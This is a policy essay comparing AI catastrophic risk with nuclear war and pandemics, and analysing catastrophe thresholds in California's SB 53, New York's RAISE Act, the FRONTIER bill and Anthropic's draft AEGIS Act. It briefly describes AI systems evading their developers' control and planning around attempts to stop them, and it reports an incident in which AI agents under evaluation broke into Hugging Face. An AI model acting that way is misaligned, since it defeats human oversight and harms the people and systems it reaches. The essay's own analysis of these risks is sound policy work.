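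A rough calculation, much simpler than the commission's, shows how strongly the result depends on these numbers. Suppose everyone died in 2050, when about 10 billion people were alive. By 2100, 500 billion years of life would have been lost (10 billion × 50). A 3 per cent chance of this gives an expected loss of 15 billion years, and a 0.4 per cent chance gives 2 billion. AI passes the threshold of a billion either way. But the figure of 10.4 billion is less reliable than it looks, because the choice of forecasters alone can change the result more than sevenfold.

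The same arithmetic explains why the commission left out asteroids. Willis and colleagues estimate that an object about three kilometres across, large enough to devastate the whole planet, strikes about once in 10 million years. The chance of a strike in the 75 years to 2100 is about 1 in 130,000. Even if it killed everyone, the expected loss would be under 4 million years. The commission also excluded "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural organisms. Dockrill notes that mirror life, too, might be able to cause extinction, but that nobody has created it and it is too early to quantify the danger. AI had an advantage over mirror life because forecasters had already quantified its risk, which has little to do with which of the two is more dangerous.

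The commission's "malicious use" category is peculiar because it includes a risk that nobody needs to intend. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the report's list of ways malicious use could lead to catastrophe. The last is "loss of control", in which AI systems adopt goals of their own that lead them to disempower or eliminate people. *TASRA* would put most such cases under wilful indifference or unexpected harm. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, describes three AI pathways and links loss of control most directly to extinction. A health minister who read only the commission's heading would prepare for terrorists and overlook loss of control.

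The other is that the commission's entry for pandemics covers only natural ones. A plague designed with AI falls under AI, and one designed without it has no obvious place on the list. This partly explains why AI shares the top level with nuclear conflict while pandemics sit one level down, with obesity and smoking. So the commission supports half of the comparison in the 2023 statement, because it places AI in the same class as nuclear war but in a higher class than natural pandemics.

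The commissioners did not intend the list as a ranking, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. They acknowledged "wide divergence" among forecasters on AI and said that their AI estimate was theoretical because no malicious AI event "of a truly global magnitude" had happened. Although both estimates are in DALYs, the AI estimate is mostly a summary of opinions, while the obesity estimate is mostly projected from data, largely records of people who are already ill.

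### Where the three hazards part ways

The best-known difference between AI and the other two is that AI lacks past events. Statisticians can use past outbreaks to estimate the chance of new ones. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* cites an estimate of 2 to 3 per cent a year for a pandemic at least as large as Covid-19. At 2.5 per cent a year, the chance over a decade is about 22 per cent. *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* (Joi, 2024) reports that another Lancet commission gave a similar figure, 23 per cent, for a disaster on that scale.

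Nuclear war falls between pandemics and AI in how much historical evidence there is about its risk. Two cities suffered nuclear attacks in 1945, and there has been no attack since. The 2026 commission counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. These incidents show how a war might start, but we can't use them to calculate how often one would, because none of them led to war. AI has caused small disasters, and may have contributed to the flash crash of 2010, but it has caused none on a global scale. That is a poor reason for confidence, because in 1944 nobody could have estimated the danger of nuclear war from past nuclear attacks, as there had been none.

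The hazards also differ in speed. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour. A new virus takes weeks or months to spread around the world, which leaves time for quarantines and possibly vaccines. Harms from AI have no typical speed. An AI-run cyberattack might take hours, while the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could take decades, so a warning system suited to the first would not work for the second.

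Restricting AI would mean giving up more benefits than restricting nuclear weapons or pathogen research. Dismantling a warhead takes away nothing that most people use, although states that rely on nuclear deterrence would say that they lose their security. Research on dangerous pathogens helps scientists make vaccines, but a government can forbid the riskiest experiments without affecting most of medicine. The Lancet commission itself called AI's potential to improve health and wellbeing "enormous". A model that is good enough at biology to help design a pathogen is probably also good enough to help design a treatment, so banning such models would also prevent scientists from using them to develop treatments. Limits on a handful of the most powerful models would sacrifice much less than limits on AI in general, unless those few models turn out to produce most of the benefits.

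The strongest practical argument for comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that both depend on inputs that governments could control. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large, specialised plants that are hard to hide, and inspectors can measure the material. The most advanced AI models need large numbers of specialised chips. Very few companies can manufacture these chips, and the data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are difficult to conceal.

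The comparison with nuclear weapons no longer holds once developers have trained a model. The model is then a file that a thief can copy or its owner can publish for anyone to download. Running it takes far less hardware than training it did. At this stage AI looks more like a pathogen, which can multiply from a tiny sample. Pathogens also occur in nature, and scientists can make some of them from scratch. Canadian researchers announced in 2017 that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders, but this is a weaker barrier than guarding a stock of uranium. Restricting chips therefore gives governments a good deal of control over who trains the next powerful model, but much less over who uses an existing one.

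The three risks also differ in who controls their source. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each keeps them under military guard. Dangerous pathogens exist in animals and in laboratories run by governments, universities and companies. Private companies build the leading AI models and earn money by giving as many people as possible access to them. Governments that regulate AI therefore have to regulate a product with millions of paying users, which they never had to do with nuclear weapons.

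Finally, an AI system that can plan and act might notice an attempt to stop it and work around it. A warhead stays where it is until someone launches it, and a virus spreads and mutates without help but cannot plan around a quarantine. Arms inspectors and epidemiologists therefore have no experience with a hazard that can plan against them. The Lancet commission considered such AI systems most dangerous if they gained access to financial networks, infrastructure or physical tools "in the real world". Withholding that access would reduce the danger, but people also have commercial reasons to grant it. If loss of control is possible at all, it is the biggest difference between AI and the other two hazards.

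| | Nuclear war | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past events | Two attacks in 1945; many close calls | Many, some killing millions | None on a global scale |
| Speed | Minutes to hours, then years of famine | Weeks to years | Hours to decades |
| Benefits lost through restriction | Few outside deterrence | Some medical research | Potentially very large |
| Main point of control | Uranium and plutonium | Laboratories and DNA orders | Chips, mostly before training ends |
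| Who holds the hazard | Nine states | Nature and many laboratories | Mainly companies, plus anyone who downloads a model |
| Can it act by itself? | No | It spreads without aims | Possibly, with aims |

Policymakers who work by analogy would therefore need to borrow from nuclear policy for training models and from public health policy for their spread, and to write new policy for systems that act on their own.

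### AI as "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with weapons and instead compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can remain in control of AI and that its effects will build up over decades, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did. They do not mean that AI is harmless or unimportant. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty, and do not attach probabilities to it.

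Their argument begins with the delay between a new capability and its effects on society. Researchers improve a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations learn to use the products and rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own delays. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took decades. Hospitals, banks and power companies have further reasons for caution, because their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators oversee them. If AI reaches the most sensitive parts of society last, people will have time to discover its faults.

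The essay covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment in this light. On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model safe on its own, because the model often lacks the information needed to tell a harmless request from a harmful one. The same persuasive email could be part of an advertising campaign or a fraud. They would therefore put more of the defence in email filters, browsers and the habits of recipients.

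This leads to Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy advice, *resilience*, which means society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They contrast this with what they call nonproliferation, or attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing models. They think such limits will be hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and training becomes cheaper. They also expect the limits to do damage, because if society relies on a few authorised companies, a fault in one company's model reaches everyone, those companies gain power, and fewer outsiders can study the technology or build defences with it. They argue that measures intended for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

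In slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track", and advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote the spread of AI. Spreading AI supports resilience because defenders need good tools too.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but objects to their logic, because a technology can have gradual effects at first without resembling earlier technologies. The objection is correct, but it doesn't refute their policy advice. The post even suggests that the advice may be right for the opposite reason, since if AI is exceptionally powerful, Western countries can't safely slow their own defences while their adversaries speed up. People who disagree about whether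 AI is normal can therefore still agree that hospitals need better protection against hackers.

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is spreading faster than the essay claims. They say this is partly because doctors, programmers and other professionals started using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to adopt them.

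Misuse is a more serious difficulty. Slow adoption protects a hospital from its own mistakes with AI, but not from other people's use of it. Terrorists who want help with a pathogen need one capable model, and they can use it without getting a regulator's permission or redesigning a factory. The cautious institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe will also be slow to adopt AI for defence, so the gap between what models can do and what most organisations do with them may favour attackers. Rapid progress in the models widens this gap, though it does not refute the essay, which is mainly about adoption.

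Resilience cannot help after extinction, and in the RAND assessment, Willis and colleagues could not say what recovery from an AI catastrophe would involve. Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because a disaster usually has to happen through something familiar, such as a disease, a power failure or a war, and societies can strengthen themselves against each of these. This approach works well when AI amplifies such threats, but poorly against a system that could switch to another route when people blocked the first. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a system unlikely, and most of the disagreement about policy is over whether they are right.

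Kapoor and Narayanan have since made the condition more explicit. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with members of the AI Futures Project, they agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed "strong" artificial general intelligence, able to do nearly everything people can do, in the near future. This is a real concession, because it makes their claim that AI is a normal technology depend on which kind of AI exists at the time. They also agreed that the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue intended goals was unsolved, and that governments should be able to track what happens inside the industry. The subtitle of their later essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, is "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance", which suggests that they still prefer ordinary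 regulation to emergency measures.

### Does the comparison distract from present harms?

Some critics of the 2023 statement worry more about the comparison's effect on public debate than about its accuracy. They argue that if people think about extinction, they will pay less attention to discrimination, fraud and surveillance, which AI already makes worse.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society,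 such as bias and misinformation, or described its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The simplest form of the theory that fear of extinction reduces other worries therefore looks wrong, at least for ordinary readers.

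The experiments can't show how a parliament would divide its attention among risks. A survey participant can express more worry about one risk without expressing less about any other, but a legislator has a fixed number of committee days and a ministry has a fixed budget, so giving more to one risk means giving less to something else. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines. Years of news coverage might change what editors print, what researchers get grants to study and what ambitious officials work on, and such a survey wouldn't measure these changes.

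The EU's AI Act regulates systemic risk as well as AI in hiring, policing and credit, so one law can address both kinds of harm. But Hugging Face complained that under the first draft of the EU code, a few dramatic categories would absorb the resources. This could happen even under a law that covers every harm on paper, if its enforcers spend most of their time on two or three.

In the Lancet report, the commissioners deliberately put poor education and high blood pressure on the same list as nuclear war. Yet Anderson, Dockrill and Common Dreams all led their headlines with the end of the world or the threat of extinction, although only two of the 17 threats had anything to do with either. Extinction clearly attracts headlines, but it is less clear that it draws readers away from obesity, since Anderson and Dockrill both went on to discuss obesity, and some of their readers might not otherwise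 have seen an article about it.

Calling AI "normal" can also distract people. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, praises Narayanan and Kapoor's label as a catchphrase but points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and the displacement of workers. A lobbyist could still easily quote the essay's title against those laws. Legislators cannot use either side's slogan to decide how much time to spend on fraud.

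### Do companies gain from the comparison?

Another objection is that AI companies talk about extinction because it helps them. It could help them achieve *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. The comparison with nuclear weapons could serve this purpose because it suggests licences, secrecy and a small number of trusted holders. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests, but a start-up may not be able to, and a group that publishes its models for free can't control what people do with them.

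Some of the timing fits this account. On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. In June, Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had meanwhile lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. It was at least convenient for the company to call for regulation in general while resisting a particular regulation. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's AI research group, said that year that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models.

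But the theory does not explain the signatories well. Many were academics with no product to protect. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. According to Anderson, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". People who wanted to protect their employer's market position would be unlikely to quit and speak out like this. CNN reports that Anthropic also warned potential investors that its models could pose a "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity". This is weaker evidence of sincerity, since companies list even remote dangers in such documents to avoid being sued, but it is still an unusual warning for a company selling shares.

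The companies also have not consistently behaved like firms trying to keep out competitors. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Meta and Google opposed it too. Anthropic first asked for changes and then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The bill would have been a poor way to burden smaller rivals, because it applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

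Capture can also weaken or prevent regulation. A company can sign a statement about extinction, enjoy the reputation for responsibility, and then oppose each bill on its details. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. The experts worried mostly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, as one of the industry's methods. Seventeen interviews can't show how often this method succeeds, but they do suggest that the outcome the objection usually describes, in which frightened politicians hand big companies a strict licensing system, is only one possibility and perhaps not the most likely.

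The critics also have interests. Meta, none of whose leaders signed the statement, had built much of its AI strategy around models that anyone could download, and strict rules on powerful models would have threatened that strategy. Either side's motives are weak evidence about whether the risk is real, just as a vaccine maker's profits are weak evidence about whether a virus is dangerous.

They are a reason to look closely at who would bear the cost of a proposed rule. A licence that every developer must hold before training a model favours companies that already have lawyers and revenue, even if the danger is as great as those companies claim. Duties that begin only at a very high level of computing power or spending fall mainly on the largest companies. But if the threshold stays fixed while training budgets rise, smaller firms would gradually come under the rules too, which can help the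 largest companies.

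## How large must the harm be?

People who agree on which kinds of harm count can still disagree about how large the harm must be. The thresholds in use range from about 50 people to about 820 million (a tenth of humanity), a roughly 16-million-fold difference.

### The thresholds in use

The lowest figures come from American legislation. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models enacted in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

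New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says New York and California define catastrophic risk the same way (*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). In Congress, six representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill repeats both figures (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

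The British government uses a scale instead of a single threshold. Its National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies that could strike the United Kingdom, rates the impact of each from one to five. Researchers use far higher thresholds. An MIT survey using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's, asked about harms above a million deaths or $100 billion. Forecasting studies, including the 2022 tournament that supplied the Lancet commission's AI figures, often define a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity.

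| Source | Label | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| British register, level 1 | Minor | 1–8 deaths | Millions of pounds |
| British register, level 2 | Limited | 9–40 deaths | Tens of millions |
| British register, level 3 | Moderate | 41–200 deaths | Hundreds of millions |
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act (New York, final version) | Catastrophic | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
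| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026) | Catastrophic | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| British register, level 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 deaths | Billions of pounds |
| British register, level 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions |
| MIT Delphi survey | Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |
| Forecasting studies | Catastrophic | A tenth of humanity, about 820 million deaths | None |

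The Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in 2017. A disaster with that death toll would count as catastrophic in California but moderate on the British scale. California's cost threshold, about £750 million, also falls within the British moderate level, so its death and cost thresholds are at least consistent with each other.

The British scale has a different weakness in that its top level has no upper limit. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom, but it would score the same for deaths as an emergency that killed 1,001. The scale is good enough for planning hospital beds and shelters, but it can't distinguish a disaster the country would survive from one that would destroy it.

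Much of the gap between the figures comes from their different purposes. Forecasters want to isolate events that would change the course of history. California's legislators wanted developers to look for dangers early, and a developer that waited for proof that its model could kill millions would act too late. The exact figure hardly matters for contagious weapons, since a virus that can kill 51 people can probably kill far more. It matters more for cyberattacks, which can do damage of any size.

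Still, 50 casualties can't be the test of a societal-scale risk, since most Californians would learn of such an event from the news.

### SB 53's definition, phrase by phrase

SB 53 defines a *risk*, so a model can meet the definition before it has hurt anyone. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no numerical threshold for either term. "Foreseeable" presumably excludes dangers that no reasonable developer could have anticipated, and "material" excludes trivial ones. It is unclear whether a very unlikely risk can be material because the harm would be enormous. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model helps someone kill 60 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it helps someone kill a million. The expected toll is 0.6 deaths in the first case and 100 in the second, but a developer that considered only likelihood might report the first risk and dismiss the second.

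The developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the harm, but the model doesn't have to be the only or main cause. If terrorists use a model's advice to grow and release a virus, the developer can still fall within the definition, even though the terrorists contributed more to the harm.

The harm must also arise from "a single incident". This requirement excludes almost everything that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because gradual harms don't arise from a single incident. It also makes a crime that consists of many small acts hard to classify. For example, an AI system acting without supervision might defraud 100,000 pensioners of $15,000 each. The total loss of $1.5 billion passes the threshold only if the whole campaign counts as one incident, since each theft alone is far too small.

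Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight leaves a gap. If criminals closely direct a model while it breaks into a hospital's network, the attack seems to fall outside the definition however much harm it does, unless the model escapes their control. The FRONTIER bill narrows the gap by adding "cyber" weapons to the list of weapons. It also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance that is "not publicly available", which could cover quite basic help that nobody had published.

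California also excludes information that people can find "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer is therefore not responsible for a chatbot that repeats a textbook, but it can't excuse its chatbot's answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. A model that gathers steps from fifty obscure papers and corrects their mistakes is a harder case, because the finished recipe isn't public even though every fact in it is.

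The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. "Property" includes intangible property, such as data or a patent, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as a loss of property.

Under California's statute, a harm of any size falls outside the class unless a frontier model caused it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that California might then need another law.

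### From 100 people to 50

In July 2025 the threshold in SB 53 was still more than 100 people. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators that month, describes a definition that was broader in almost every other way. Harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so the campaign against pensioners would have counted as a whole. The dangerous capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack as well as conducting one. Damage to "rights in money or property" counted, which might have made it easier to include purely financial losses.

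By September the figure was 50, and most of the broader wording was gone. The committee's analysis from that month, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explains that legislators had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns, for example by dropping a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The halved casualty figure, which widened the bill, isn't on the list of changes. It may have been a concession to supporters.

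New York later made the same change. The original RAISE Act covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version adopted California's term and its figure of more than 50.

Halving the casualty threshold probably changed less than the new wording around it. The lower threshold adds only incidents with 51 to 100 casualties and no more than $1 billion in damage, whereas removing help with cyberattacks excluded a whole kind of harm. The committee's synopsis can also mislead readers, because it refers to "more than 50 deaths" when 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough.

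There is no obvious way to change either figure without a new law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but this review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER bill would let officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, partly to allow for inflation, but would leave the $1 billion fixed. At 3 per cent inflation, its real value would halve in about 23 years.

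### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

The same figures appear in a draft bill with a different purpose, the AEGIS Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report of 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing the draft to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order the halt.

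California uses the threshold mainly to define which dangers developers must plan for and disclose. Under the draft, officials would have to show that the threshold was met before a judge could stop a model, so a threshold that is low for planning and disclosure can be high for stopping a model.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the bill would not cover a model likely to kill only a few people, or AI-powered fraud. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes several other critics, who focused on the legal test around the figures. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called the bar "absurdly high", because officials would also have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer.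 Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, said the draft was weaker in places than existing state laws, including in the types of risk it covered. California's list of weapons, for instance, includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

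Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law. He said that it would not absolve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools, and he conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The threshold's origin in California law doesn't justify using it for a different purpose. His assurance about other tools also seems to conflict with CNA's account that the draft explicitly prohibits every other federal agency from suspending a model.

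Mowshowitz, who quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, applied the threshold to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Mowshowitz argued that without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the break-in "would not trigger anything", even though any reasonable person would want it reported. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident the leading laboratories had disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

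The example is strong, but Mowshowitz concludes too much from it. The draft's figures describe the harm a model could cause, so officials could argue that agents able to break into one company might do far more damage elsewhere. Cimino also said that the draft required companies to report when a model broke out of containment and reached outside systems, and the break-in would probably have qualified. The case shows why reporting needs its own, lower threshold. Under SB 53, a developer generally has to report a loss of control as such only if it causes death or injury, while under the FRONTIER bill the loss of control is enough.

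The word "imminent" may matter more than either number when deciding whether to halt a model. Terrorists who design a virus with a model's help might still need months to make it. If a judge considered the danger imminent only when they were ready to release the virus, halting the model would come too late. The FRONTIER bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk more broadly, as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present long before the harm occurs.

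One argument for a high bar is that it makes abuse harder. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considered Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER bill. He pointed out that a president who disliked a company could abuse a power to shut down its models. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since Washington had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. It also had a commercial interest in making such orders difficult. But a judge's review protects companies against abuse whatever the casualty threshold, so the risk of abuse is a better argument for court review than for a threshold of 50.

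By early December, Congress had turned to newer proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three of them, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

### Five cases

The numerical thresholds settle fewer cases than one might expect. The table applies SB 53, the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk and the 2022 US Act's definition of global catastrophic risk to five imagined harms. It assumes that each harm was foreseeable, involved models that were among the most advanced, and affected Europe.

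| Case | SB 53 | EU AI Act | 2022 US Act | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use a model to design a virus that kills 100 million people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether the model's help went beyond public information |
| A model acting alone shuts down card payments, and businesses lose $2 billion in sales | Doubtful | Yes | No | Whether lost sales are lost property |
| AI propaganda damages one country's elections for ten years | No | Probably | No | "Single incident" and the listed routes |
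| Companies replace a third of all workers with AI | No | Possibly | Uncertain | Whether damage to property is necessary |
| Hundreds of AI trading agents set off a crash that wipes out $3 trillion in share value | No | Doubtful | Probably not | The exclusion of share values |

*The engineered pandemic* is easily large enough to qualify. In California, a developer would instead dispute how much its model had contributed and whether the terrorists could have found the same instructions in a library. Under the EU definition, the question would be whether much weaker models would have helped them as much. The 2022 Act has no such test because its definition concerns the size of the event, not its cause.

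*The cyberattack* might not qualify under SB 53, even though the model acts without supervision and the $2 billion loss is twice the threshold, because that threshold applies to damage to property or loss of it. Suppose that repairing computers and restoring data costs $300 million, and the other $1.7 billion is sales that shops never made. A court might decide that this lost income was not the shops' property, which would leave the attack well below the threshold. A direct theft of $2 billion would meet it. The EU definition has no minimum sum, and the European Commission's code already names large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk. For the 2022 Act, $2 billion is tiny compared with a world economy of more than $100 trillion, but the attack might still qualify under that Act's looser category of threats, which includes the systemic failure of critical infrastructure.

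*The damage to elections* meets no part of California's definition. There is no single incident, propaganda is not among the listed acts, and lost trust is neither an injury nor property damage. If a disputed result led to riots in which 60 people died, the death toll would be high enough, but the model would still not have done anything on the list. The EU definition covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a developer's main argument would be that older, cheaper models can also produce propaganda. Under the 2022 Act, one country's broken elections would not qualify because they do not set back civilisation worldwide, though the same decline in fifty democracies might.

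*Mass unemployment* could cost far more than $1 billion in wages. SB 53 doesn't cover it, because no one's property is damaged and the models are doing what their buyers paid for. It would easily meet the EU's market condition, but a negative effect on society would be harder to show, since most people might be better off if their government shared the gains well. The 2022 Act gives no clear answer for the same reason. Unemployment would set civilisation back if it brought down governments around the world, but might not if it meant a comfortable early retirement for a third of the workforce.

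*The market crash* involves the largest sum in the table, but California excludes share values, which make up nearly all of it. Even if the crash also destroyed more than $1 billion of other property, it would not qualify, because buying and selling shares is not one of the listed acts. The EU definition fits badly because the danger comes from how the agents interact rather than from what any one model can do. Under the 2022 Act, the crash could become a global catastrophe if it stops international trade, but not if central banks contain it within a week.

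SB 53 clearly includes only one of the five. The EU definition could include all of them, mostly because it leaves so much to the judgement of whoever applies it. The choice of definition determines whether a $3 trillion loss counts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with foreign rules, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation even when the details seemed small.

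### Deaths, money and lost freedom

SB 53 sets separate thresholds for casualties and property damage, and exceeding either one is enough. Under its definition, an attack that seriously injures 51 people and destroys nothing is catastrophic, but one that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property is not. A law could avoid this result by adding the two kinds of harm together, but it would have to specify how much property damage counts as equivalent to a casualty.

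The thresholds already imply an exchange rate between money and lives. SB 53 equates $1 billion with 50 casualties, or $20 million per person. The MIT survey equates $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per person, which is lower by a factor of 200. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13 million in 2023 when it weighed the costs and benefits of safety rules. Probably nobody calculated either of the AI rates, and both follow from the choice of round numbers. But an official using the MIT threshold would give a costly cyberattack far more weight, relative to casualties, than an official using SB 53's.

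The Lancet commission measures harm in healthy years of life, which lets it count injuries and illnesses in proportion and avoids putting a price on death. This unit doesn't directly measure lost freedom. People who live under permanent surveillance may be in excellent health, and the commission's method would count their situation as a loss only to the extent that it made them ill or shortened their lives.

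Economists sometimes estimate the value of things that have no market price by asking what people would pay to keep them. This works well enough for a park, but for the right to vote it would give more weight to the rich, who can pay more. It would also undercount the loss to people who had grown up under an AI-run dictatorship and had never known anything else.

The British register avoids some of these problems by scoring disruption to essential services, environmental damage and other harms alongside deaths and cost. A legislature could similarly set a threshold for political harm based on how many people lost an effective vote and for how long. Ten million people for one election might be a reasonable starting point. Someone would still have to decide when a vote had stopped being effective, and that decision might fall to the government that had benefited from the change.

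## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and can anyone estimate it?

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way an insurer calculates the chance of a car crash, because there are no past cases to count. Researchers have instead asked experts and practised forecasters for their estimates, which range from less than 0.1 per cent to more than 20 per cent for the years to 2030 alone. Much of this gap comes from different definitions of a catastrophe, but people who answer the same question also disagree widely.

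### The Delphi study

The highest estimates come from the MIT survey whose threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. Between rounds, they read one another's anonymous reasons.

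The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments keep their existing practices but add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks the panel considered most severe overall.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
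|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
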